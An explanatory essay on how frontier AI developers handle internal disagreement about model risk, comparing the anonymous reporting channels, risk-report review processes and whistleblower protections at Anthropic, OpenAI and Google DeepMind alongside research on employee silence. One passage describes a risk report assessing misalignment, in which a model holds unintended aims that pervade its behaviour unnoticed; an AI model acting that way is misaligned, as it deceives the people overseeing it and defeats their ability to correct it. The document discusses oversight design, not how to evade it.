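# Anonymity and accountability in how frontier AI developers discuss risk internally

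## Who decides about risk inside an AI developer, and who can object

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. In 2023 and 2024, each published a safety policy naming the dangerous abilities the company would watch for, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research, and describing how it would respond if a model had them. The policies began as voluntary promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

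Under such policies, the people who see a danger first are rarely the people who decide whether to release a model. An engineer who runs the tests knows which of them crashed and which results looked odd, while the executive who approves the release mostly reads what others have written up. This gap matters because the tests often do not settle whether a model is too dangerous to release. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. By November, the company had decided that it had met a later version of that threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this decision on what it expected of future models, and one day earlier it had judged, with stated uncertainty,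 that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, but neither followed directly from a measurement, and a colleague with the same evidence could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

Organisations have tried several ways to bring out disagreement about risk, including anonymous reporting channels, pre-mortems (in which a team assumes its plan has failed and writes down why), and risk ratings collected from people before they see anyone else's. These methods make it easier to speak up, but some also make a concern harder to check, answer or act on.

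### Three kinds of report and two kinds of accountability

Suppose an evaluator believes that a biology test understated a model's ability because the team gave the model too little time to work. The evaluator can make an identified report by circulating a signed note, so anyone who doubts it knows whom to ask. In a confidential report, the evaluator tells one named recipient, perhaps a compliance officer, who keeps the evaluator's name from everyone else. If the report is anonymous, nobody who receives it knows who wrote it.

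People often call a confidential report anonymous, and the confusion can hurt someone because the two protections fail in different ways. Confidentiality fails if the person who promised to keep the reporter's name secret reveals it, perhaps under pressure from a superior or a court, while anonymity fails if someone can identify the reporter from the message or the system that carried it.

"Accountability" also has two senses. The speaker's accountability is the duty of a person who states a concern or a rating to produce the evidence, take questions, and admit any mistake. The decision-maker's accountability is the duty of those who decide to respond to a concern, give reasons, and answer for the outcome. Anonymity removes the speaker's accountability more or less by definition (though a confidential author still answers to the one recipient), but it need not affect the decision-maker's.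 A chief executive who gets an unsigned note about the biology test can order a rerun, or write down why the original result stands, and can send that answer to the whole staff so that it also reaches the evaluator.

Unlike a named author, an anonymous author who gets no reply can't complain of being ignored without giving up their anonymity. Executives can therefore be held accountable for how they treat unsigned concerns only if someone else, such as a board, an outside body or the whole workforce, sees both the concern and the response. So it makes sense to start with who sees what, and who decides, at each developer.

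### Anthropic: two people decide, two bodies learn of it

Anthropic describes its decision-making chain in the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. Under the RSP, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. A model that arrives between reports gets its own, narrower analysis if it is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed in public.

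Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks for internal comments, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis, and claims that need more evidence or clearer wording. It usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may revise the text in response. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what follows from it for developing or releasing models. Once they approve the report, they send it, with their decisions and the internal comments, to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

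When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described its trustees as independent of the company's management and investors, and said they hold no Anthropic shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the trust as controlling the company's board, but expects Anthropic's planned stock market listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement.

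Ordinarily, the Board and the trust learn of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. They must approve a Risk Report only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In such an argument, Anthropic concedes that the danger from AI across the industry is high but claims that its own models add relatively little to it, given what competitors' models already do. Requiring further approval makes sense here because a company could use the same reasoning to excuse nearly any risk, as long as its competitors were taking it too.

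Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the marginal argument plays a "major role" and so triggers the approval requirement. Presumably the people who write and approve the report do. If they conclude that the absolute risk is low, they do not need the marginal argument, and the requirement does not apply. If an employee comments that this conclusion is wrong, the Board and the trust will receive the comment but do not have to vote on the conclusion. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

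None of this prevents the company from being more careful than its rules demand, but that extra caution is at its leaders' discretion. Anthropic reserves the right to pause in circumstances that its policy does not cover. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

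### Where Anthropic's staff can object

One of the two main ways employees can object is by commenting on the draft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows the kind of document they comment on. It assesses misalignment, the possibility that a model has aims its makers did not intend, through a series of numbered claims, many of them worded as probabilities. It rates severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour unnoticed as "very unlikely", and the company as "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist. The report also has a section for Claude, Anthropic's own model, to review the assessment. A human critic of such a document will often find no false statement in it, and will instead object that "very unlikely" should be "unlikely", or that an earlier claim does not adequately support the later ones that depend on it.

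Comments from the comment round must go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the decision, and afterwards go to the Board and the trust, so a middle manager cannot easily suppress an inconvenient one. The policy does not require the chief executive and the RSO to reply to comments or explain why they rejected them. Anthropic also does not specify whether commenters sign their names.

Staff can also object by submitting a noncompliance report, either anonymously or under their own names, which Anthropic undertakes to investigate under a separate reporting policy. But these reports are for potential breaches of the RSP. Someone who believes that the chief executive and the RSO followed every step and still got the answer wrong has no breach to report. The outside review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year has the same limit, since it checks whether the company followed its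 procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The firmest guarantees therefore cover complaints about process. Staff can raise disagreements about the risk itself only in the comment round, even though most of the difficulty lies in those disagreements when thresholds depend on judgement.

To object to a Risk Report, employees also need to have read it. Before version 3.4, Anthropic's policy promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the complete report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest of the regular-clearance staff. Anthropic explains that some facts are both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely, especially as the company grows. That is a fair reason, but the change means fewer people could spot an error in the withheld passages, and an anonymous critic of those passages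 would be easier to identify.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff body that reviews severe risks, studies these reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides what to do, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. As at Anthropic, the directors do not ordinarily have to approve a release beforehand. Unlike at Anthropic, an OpenAI chief executive who wants to go further than the SAG advises must act against a recorded recommendation.

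OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company implements it. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's general round of comments before the decision, so an employee outside the drafting teams and the SAG may learn of an assessment too late to influence it.

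That description may not hold for long. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a model called Astra had come close to its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Who does the underlying work is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Whether the team still exists affects who can object, because an advisory group can only consider doubts that someone has had the time and standing to write down.

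Google DeepMind has published less about who makes these decisions. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan went for approval to corporate bodies "such as" DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 version allowed general release of a model past a critical level only after the "appropriate corporate governance function" had found the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate. Neither version names an individual who decides, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for ignoring a warning, and neither sets up a dedicated channel for staff objections.

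In 2026, two of these companies began bringing in outside evaluators, which gave employees someone else to talk to about risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for outside evaluators to have access like that of employees, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announces a similar pilot with four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under protocols that cover discussions with employees. A worried engineer may find it easier to talk to someone whose career does not depend on the chief executive, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

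### The "Right to Warn" letter

Two years before these pilots, a group of employees had asked for something more formal. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, left the company. The same month the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI withdrew the terms, and in late May it announced a new Safety and Security Committee. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, many of the committee's members already sat on OpenAI's board.

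A week later, on June 4, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that internal arrangements of this sort were insufficient. AI companies, they wrote, knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public did not, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without an effective regulator, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements left them free to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct, and many of the risks in question involved none.

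The signatures are stronger evidence of fear than the text. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any developer to sign by name.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies should not use agreements or threats to vested pay to suppress criticism about risk, and should support a culture of open criticism. They should provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. They should also not retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process before going public once one existed, but said employees should remain free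 to speak out until then.

The letter does not define "verifiably", but it most naturally means that employees should be able to check that the process hides the author's identity without relying on the employer's word. The list of recipients matters as much, because a regulator and an independent body that receive a concern along with the board can ask the company what it did about it. The signatories were asking to raise concerns without having to answer for them personally, while making decision-makers more accountable.

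OpenAI responded by pointing to its existing anonymous integrity hotline and its new committee, and in October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns. Google declined to comment to *The New York Times*. Also in October 2024, Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its RSP, which included an anonymous route for reporting noncompliance and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Nothing in the policy's changelog indicates that the letter prompted these changes.

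Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy meets part of the letter's request. It includes the promise on non-disparagement and a promise to protect reporters from retaliation. It also allows anonymous reports, but all the recipients it names are within the company's own governance: the RSO, at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and a member of the Board if the report concerns the RSO's own conduct. It does not provide for anonymous reports to a regulator or an independent organisation, and it gives staff no way to check that an anonymous report will stay anonymous.

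## Why people keep quiet about risks they see

A reporting channel does not help someone who has already decided to say nothing. An evaluator who thinks a biology test understated a model's ability might stay quiet because they expect their manager to punish them for holding up a release, or to listen politely and release the model anyway. They might not want to criticize a friend who designed the test. Or they might assume that more senior people have already seen the flaw and had good reason to discount it.

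People may keep quiet about a risk because they fear punishment, think speaking up is futile, or feel loyalty or deference. A manager can't tell from their silence which reason applies. Anonymity helps a great deal with fear of punishment but much less with the other reasons.

### What employees say when asked

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. They worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up.

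Twelve of the 40 interviewees feared being seen as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale. Eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, nine feared retaliation such as losing a job or promotion, and eight did not want to upset or harm someone else. Many gave more than one reason. A couple more interviews could have changed the order of these reasons, but retaliation was clearly only one worry among several. Thirteen people also mentioned their own lack of experience or tenure. This is the study's closest evidence of deference, though junior staff may keep quiet because they feel powerless, not because they trust their seniors' judgement.

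People worried about being labeled a "troublemaker" because colleagues stop trusting someone with that label and leave them out of discussions. Without colleagues' cooperation, the work gets harder and eventually the person's career suffers, even if no manager retaliates.

The interviewees were fairly young and were recalling past events. Milliken and colleagues suspect that, if anything, they undercounted silence, because MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up. Twenty-six of the 34 also believed that co-workers knew about the same problem and felt just as uneasy about raising it. A manager who hears no objections from a team of ten therefore can't assume that all ten have independently judged that all is well.

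Some of the fear may be justified. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Undermining free (workplace) speech* (2016) describes a study of 138 pairs of employees and co-workers in Belgium. Employees reported more abuse from their supervisors if their co-workers saw them as resisting constructively. However, the abuse might have come first and provoked the resistance.

Anonymity protects people from punishment, labels and damaged relationships for as long as they stay unidentified. It only partly helps those who keep quiet out of loyalty, because the friend who designed the test still gets into trouble. It spares deferential employees the embarrassment of being wrong in public, but they still have little reason to write if they think their seniors know better. It does nothing to persuade people who expect to be ignored that raising a concern is worthwhile.

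### Unspoken rules

People may also keep quiet without weighing the decision, because they take for granted certain beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of these beliefs among employees. The first drew on interviews at a large multinational technology company. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson says that more than 230 people from all levels of the company were interviewed, and that they held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. The second study used a survey to check whether the beliefs existed more widely. The last two developed questionnaires to measure five of the beliefs, and the results helped predict silence even after accounting for other known causes.

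Agility Visual lists the five beliefs. People assume that anyone who helped create a process will be offended by suggested changes. They think they need solid data or a solution before they mention a problem. They avoid raising problems in front of their boss's superiors, and avoid embarrassing the boss in front of the team. And they expect speaking up to hurt their careers. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson found that people sometimes feel this reluctance less as fear than as a sense that speaking up would be out of place.

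The belief that people need solid data before they speak up is a particular problem for AI risk. An engineer who notices a strange test result usually can't explain it yet, and by the time they can, the model may have been released. Anonymity would let the engineer report the result above their boss without the boss knowing who did it, but it would not make a half-formed worry seem worth reporting.

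It is less certain how much these beliefs change what managers hear. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found that the beliefs were generally stable even after people were prompted to feel fear or anger, which suggests they are habits that calming people down will not quickly change. But Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, studied 1,032 employees of an investment firm and found that the beliefs had few effects on how much supervisors said their staff spoke up. Supervisors can report only what they heard, so they may be poor judges of what people withheld. Still, the study is large and gives some reason to doubt that changing these beliefs would lead employees to raise many more concerns.

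### Psychological safety

Some teams speak up much more than others, even within one company. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied this difference in terms of psychological safety, which she defined as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Members of such a team are confident that their teammates will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, asking, for instance, whether their team held mistakes against people. She also surveyed 135 managers who received the teams' work.

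Teams that felt safer did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own learning behaviour and 0.60 when the outside managers rated it. The 0.60 figure is the better guide, because the 0.80 figure comes from the same people rating both safety and learning behaviour. Confidence in the team's abilities also correlated with learning behaviour, but less strongly, and in the members' own ratings its effect disappeared once Edmondson accounted for safety.

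Edmondson measured all this at a single company and at roughly one time, so she could not rule out that teams come to feel safe because they handle errors well. Still, psychological safety differed between teams within the company, and it tended to be higher where the team leader coached well. She had earlier seen similar differences among nursing teams in a single hospital. So at an AI developer, a company-wide promise not to retaliate may matter less to an evaluator than how their own team leader reacted to the last piece of bad news.

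Safety may also be only half of what people need to speak up. Psych Safety reports that Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) used a meta-analysis and a six-month panel study to argue that speaking up and staying silent have separate causes, although researchers had long treated silence as the absence of speaking up. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* explains that people are more likely to speak up when they believe their words will have an effect, and that they deliberately withhold less when they feel safe. Anonymity can provide some of the safety, but managers have to show people that speaking up has an effect by acting on what they hear and explaining what they did.

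Other research also suggests that fear gets too much attention. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports on a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, points to evidence that apathy is a more common reason than fear. Burnout may contribute too. The 2025 meta-analysis *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* combined 84 studies covering 34,975 people and found a moderate correlation of 0.36 between burnout and staying silent or speaking up less. The correlation doesn't show whether burned-out people stop bothering to object or keeping quiet wears people out.

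### When speaking is worth the cost

A simple model ties these causes together. Let *p* be the chance that someone in charge acts on a concern, *B* the good the employee thinks this would do, and *C* the personal downside the employee expects from raising it. The employee speaks when *p* × *B* > *C*. Fear of punishment and loyalty to colleagues raise *C*. Futility means that *p* is low. Deference lowers *B*, because employees who think they are probably wrong expect little good to come from acting on their concern.

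Anonymity lowers *C*, but it can also lower *p*, because nobody can ask the author what they saw or judge whether they were in a position to see it. Suppose ten evaluators each have a different valid concern, and each values a correction at 100. (The numbers are invented.) A signed concern has a 40% chance of leading to a correction, so signing is worth 40 to each of them. For seven evaluators, *C* is 30 if they sign, so they speak. For the other three it is 50, so they stay quiet. On average, the company makes 2.8 corrections.

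Now the company opens an anonymous channel. Anonymity cuts the downside of speaking by four fifths for everyone, but halves the chance of a correction to 20%. For the three evaluators who had kept quiet, an anonymous concern is worth 20 and has a downside of 10, so they now speak. But the other seven switch to the anonymous channel too, because an anonymous note has a downside of only 6 for them and leaves them 14 ahead, compared with 10 if they sign. All ten now speak, but the company makes an average of 2.0 corrections, fewer than when only seven spoke.

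The result depends on how many people were speaking openly before. If only three of the ten had been willing to sign, the average would have risen from 1.2 corrections to 2.0. With these figures, the channel helps if fewer than half the evaluators would otherwise have signed. A company can also improve the outcome by investigating anonymous concerns well enough to raise *p*.

Real people do not calculate this neatly. Milliken and colleagues also compare the decision to weighing expected costs and benefits, but point out that frightened people more readily remember things that confirm their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. Someone following one of the unspoken rules Detert and Edmondson describe may never weigh the options at all.

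### Does an anonymous channel discourage open criticism?

In the example, anonymity does harm because people who would have signed their reports stop doing so. Detert and Ethan Burris, another management scholar, give a further reason for this in *Can Your Employees Really Speak Freely?* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2016). They argue that offering anonymity can confirm to employees that speaking openly is unsafe. Staff may reasonably conclude that a company would not hide their names unless it expected someone to misuse them. In the model, the channel therefore makes anonymous reports less risky but makes signed ones look riskier.

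Ethical Systems' *Speak Up and Call Out Culture* offers a counterargument to Detert and Burris, though it does not respond to them directly. It argues that for serious matters, such as breaches of law or policy, an anonymous third party may give employees a safe way to speak and gives the company a chance to fix the problem before it reaches the press, lawyers or the government. Employees may also trust an outside party more to protect their identity.

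If staff already know that signing is dangerous, they learn nothing new from an anonymous channel, and the worried ones gain a way to speak. The objection that such a channel could make people more cautious has more force in a team where they already disagree openly. One could test it by counting signed concerns before and after a company opens a channel. Waiting for a more open culture is a poor alternative, since Edmondson writes in HR Magazine that silence can take hold even under well-meaning managers.

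Research by Tangirala and colleagues, reported by Maryland Smith (2021), found that managers often feel threatened when employees raise concerns in public, because they fear losing control of the conversation and looking inept. An evaluator who gives the manager a signed note in private may therefore be more likely to be heeded than one who speaks up at a team meeting.

### Exit agreements, equity and fear at AI developers

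OpenAI's exit agreements show how much people can lose by speaking. Piper reported in 2024 that the agreements banned departing employees from criticizing the company for life and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity potentially worth millions of dollars. Piper then reported on documents that gave some departing employees seven days to sign and allowed the company to exclude former staff from share sales. Those sales were the main way to turn equity into cash because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly.

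Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the "Right to Warn" signatories, left without signing and said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper found Altman's signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity.

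The agreements gave former employees a new and very strong reason not to criticise OpenAI, even though they no longer needed its promotions or goodwill. Anonymity could not have protected those who refused to sign, because OpenAI knew who had signed. Since the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether former employees kept quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

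Equity can discourage employees from criticizing their company even if they haven't signed an agreement not to. An employee who owns part of the company may lose money if a safety concern delays a profitable model, and reporting the concern anonymously doesn't reduce that loss. How much this incentive sways people at AI developers is guesswork.

Direct evidence about what current staff think is mostly anecdotal. In its 2025 *Call on AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, described conversations with current and former insiders at frontier developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences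 rather than overt retaliation like termination".

These remarks fit what Milliken and colleagues heard in other industries, where people worried about their standing at least as much as about being fired. But AIWI does not say how many people it spoke to, and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to a whistleblowing group. The remarks therefore show that some insiders feel this way, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

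AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and others which found that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so this figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than reporting externally. AIWI's 2025 appeal notes that three quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisations.

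AIWI also warned in January 2026 that well-informed employees might avoid OpenAI's revised reporting channel, especially for concerns about senior leaders or catastrophic risks. It based this prediction on the policy's text, not on evidence of what employees do. When AIWI made its appeal in 2025, none of the major AI companies published figures on how many reports they received or what came of them. Employees had little besides their colleagues' experiences to help them judge whether a concern would be heeded.

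## How an anonymous report travels through a developer

Suppose an engineer reads the draft risk assessment for a new model. The draft rates the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon as low, mostly because of one evaluation. The engineer knows that the evaluation team gave the model one attempt at each task and a few minutes to work, whereas a determined person would let it try for days. The engineer thinks the test was too weak to support the rating, though nobody faked or hid a result, and would rather say so anonymously.

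Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their procedures to show roughly what would happen next. Both let the engineer exchange messages with the company anonymously. They differ more in which complaints they accept and what they promise to do about them.

### Anthropic's hotline

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three ways for employees to report safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel specifically for potential breaches of the RSP. So an engineer who notices a weak test has to work out whether it is a breach or just something the company could improve.

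Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's reporting policy, staff can raise a possible problem informally without triggering an inquiry. An engineer who asks about a test this way might learn within an hour that another team has already run a longer one. But an informal question doesn't oblige anyone to investigate, and if an anonymous report about the same test arrives a week later, colleagues will have a good idea who wrote it.

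The formal route is a hotline. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside company. The hotline carries messages in both directions. Such systems usually give the reporter a case number and a password, so they can log in later to read and answer questions. An investigator could ask the engineer which tasks the model ran out of time on and where to find the logs. With only a one-way note that "the biology test was weak," the investigator would have much less information.

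Two-way messages therefore restore some of the engineer's accountability, because the investigator can ask for evidence and will notice if none comes. But the engineer can stop logging in at any time, and each answer may help someone guess who is writing.

The engineer also has to choose who receives the report. In December 2025, AIWI wrote that reports went to the RSO, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the RSO. Staff can now instead choose an executive who does not report to the RSO. The engineer has good reason to do so, because an RSO who received this report would be reviewing an approval they had given or were about to give, and would also judge whether the RSP covered the complaint.

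Anthropic does not specify whether approving a rating on thin evidence counts as the RSO's own conduct. Complaints about the RSO's conduct also go to a member of the Board, so if it counts, nearly every serious complaint about a Risk Report should reach a Board member. Otherwise, the engineer's complaint may stay among executives until the next quarterly update.

Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly, taking proportionate corrective action if the investigation substantiates it, and documenting the report and the findings. The Board gets quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. Including these is valuable because executives can't keep a complaint from the Board by rejecting it. If an investigation substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will notify the Board promptly and may also tell the public.

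These steps could still happen too late to be useful. "Promptly" sets no deadline, and a quarterly update may reach the directors almost three months after the engineer wrote, when customers may already be using the model. The RSP also includes no promise to tell the reporter what the inquiry found.

### Two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent is the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024 and which the company's Compliance team manages. In its Raising Concerns Policy of January 12, 2026, OpenAI (2026) states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. If Compliance wants more information or a meeting, it asks through the line, and the reporter decides whether to agree.

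The policy divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, and includes fraud, harassment and leaks. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. The engineer's complaint looks like an AI Safety Concern, because OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously) and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework.

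However, OpenAI classes intentional violations of its policies on safe testing as misconduct. If the evaluation team knew that the framework called for a longer test and cut it short anyway, that would count as misconduct. The engineer can see that the test was short but probably can't see why. The classification matters because OpenAI promises much more for misconduct reports.

The company aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and routes the report to the right team. If the allegation is credible, an investigation team usually takes the lead. It gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The company updates the reporter within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as retaliation or harassment, it may check on the reporter again 30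 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

Compliance and "relevant subject matter experts" review an AI Safety Concern, though OpenAI expressly says this is not a formal investigation. They assess whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. They may conclude that this is the case, or they may take the matter to senior leadership, the SAG or the Board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for acknowledging the concern, giving an update or finishing the review.

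The two-day and 30-day limits that AIWI praised OpenAI for introducing appear only in the misconduct procedure. An engineer worried about a biological weapons test therefore has no set date for a reply, unlike a colleague reporting expenses fraud.

Still, the engineer is complaining about almost exactly that, the lack of "sufficient information". A conscientious reviewer could take the report to the SAG, which might ask for a longer test before making its recommendation. But a reviewer could also close the matter by noting that the SAG and the chief executive were already involved, without judging whether the test was any good.

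### Is a safety concern too "high context" for a hotline?

OpenAI says staff can use the Integrity Line for AI Safety Concerns at any time. But it says such concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussions about research, launches and policy, because evaluating and resolving them "can be a high context endeavor".

Whether a few minutes per task is too short depends on what the model did in that time, whether experts probed the same abilities by hand, and how heavily the rating relies on this one test. The evaluation team knows these things. In a meeting, someone might explain that the model had stopped making progress after two minutes, and the engineer could ask to see the logs. Over a hotline, the same exchange might take two weeks, since a compliance officer would have to carry technical questions back and forth. The engineer might also leave out the most useful details to avoid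 being identified.

The colleagues with the most context designed the test, and the person chairing the launch meeting may be under pressure to release the model. Well-informed people should examine the concern, but they can be people who didn't make the original decision, and the author doesn't have to be in the room. Under OpenAI's procedure, Compliance can bring in experts and put their questions to the author through the Integrity Line. A remark in a launch meeting also has no case number, and nobody has a duty to go back to it if people forget it.

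Ordinary discussion also works only if people feel safe having it. This became a public dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

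*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating a security incident. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. All three deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Koch co-leads AIWI, so he is not a neutral source, and outsiders can't tell from the two accounts who is right.

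The uncertainty is still a problem for the engineer, because OpenAI's policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Staff whose work involves talking to outside evaluators need to know where authorized discussion ends, and may well say less if they think a mistake could get them fired. Some might turn to the Integrity Line, where they can at least withhold their names, and others might not raise the matter at all.

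### When nobody has broken a rule

The engineer's complaint is a disagreement about evidence. OpenAI's policy clearly allows such a report, because an AI Safety Concern doesn't have to involve a breach. But the company also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, the company tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true but doesn't help much here, because the engineer is disputing whether the reasoning was sound. The evaluation team may have meant well and debated the matter at length, and the test could still have been too short.

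At Anthropic, the engineer would have to present the disagreement as a potential breach. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic says it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The engineer could argue that one attempt and a few minutes per task fall short of this. But the phrase appears in a list of general principles for Risk Reports, and it is vague enough to cover a wide range of tests. If the RSO decides that the principle doesn't require more testing, the complaint counts as a suggestion for improvement, and the duties to investigate it and tell the Board may not apply.

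Neither company's published procedure guarantees the engineer a reasoned answer to the question of whether the test was strong enough.

The companies have a fair defence. Formal investigations work well for establishing what happened, such as whether someone altered a record or skipped a required approval, but less well for deciding how long a model should get to attempt a task. Evaluation teams make dozens of such choices for every model. If any unsigned note could start an investigation into any of them, staff might spend more time defending old tests than running better ones.

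But the company can answer a complaint without an investigation. Someone competent who did not work on the test could read the complaint, look at the logs and write a paragraph in reply. In this case the company could also run the test again for longer and see whether the score changes. Many disagreements over judgement include an empirical question like this one, and settling it may take less effort than arguing about which channel the complaint belongs in.

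### What California's SB 53 requires

Companies can change these policies because they write them. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, sets a legal minimum for some developers. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

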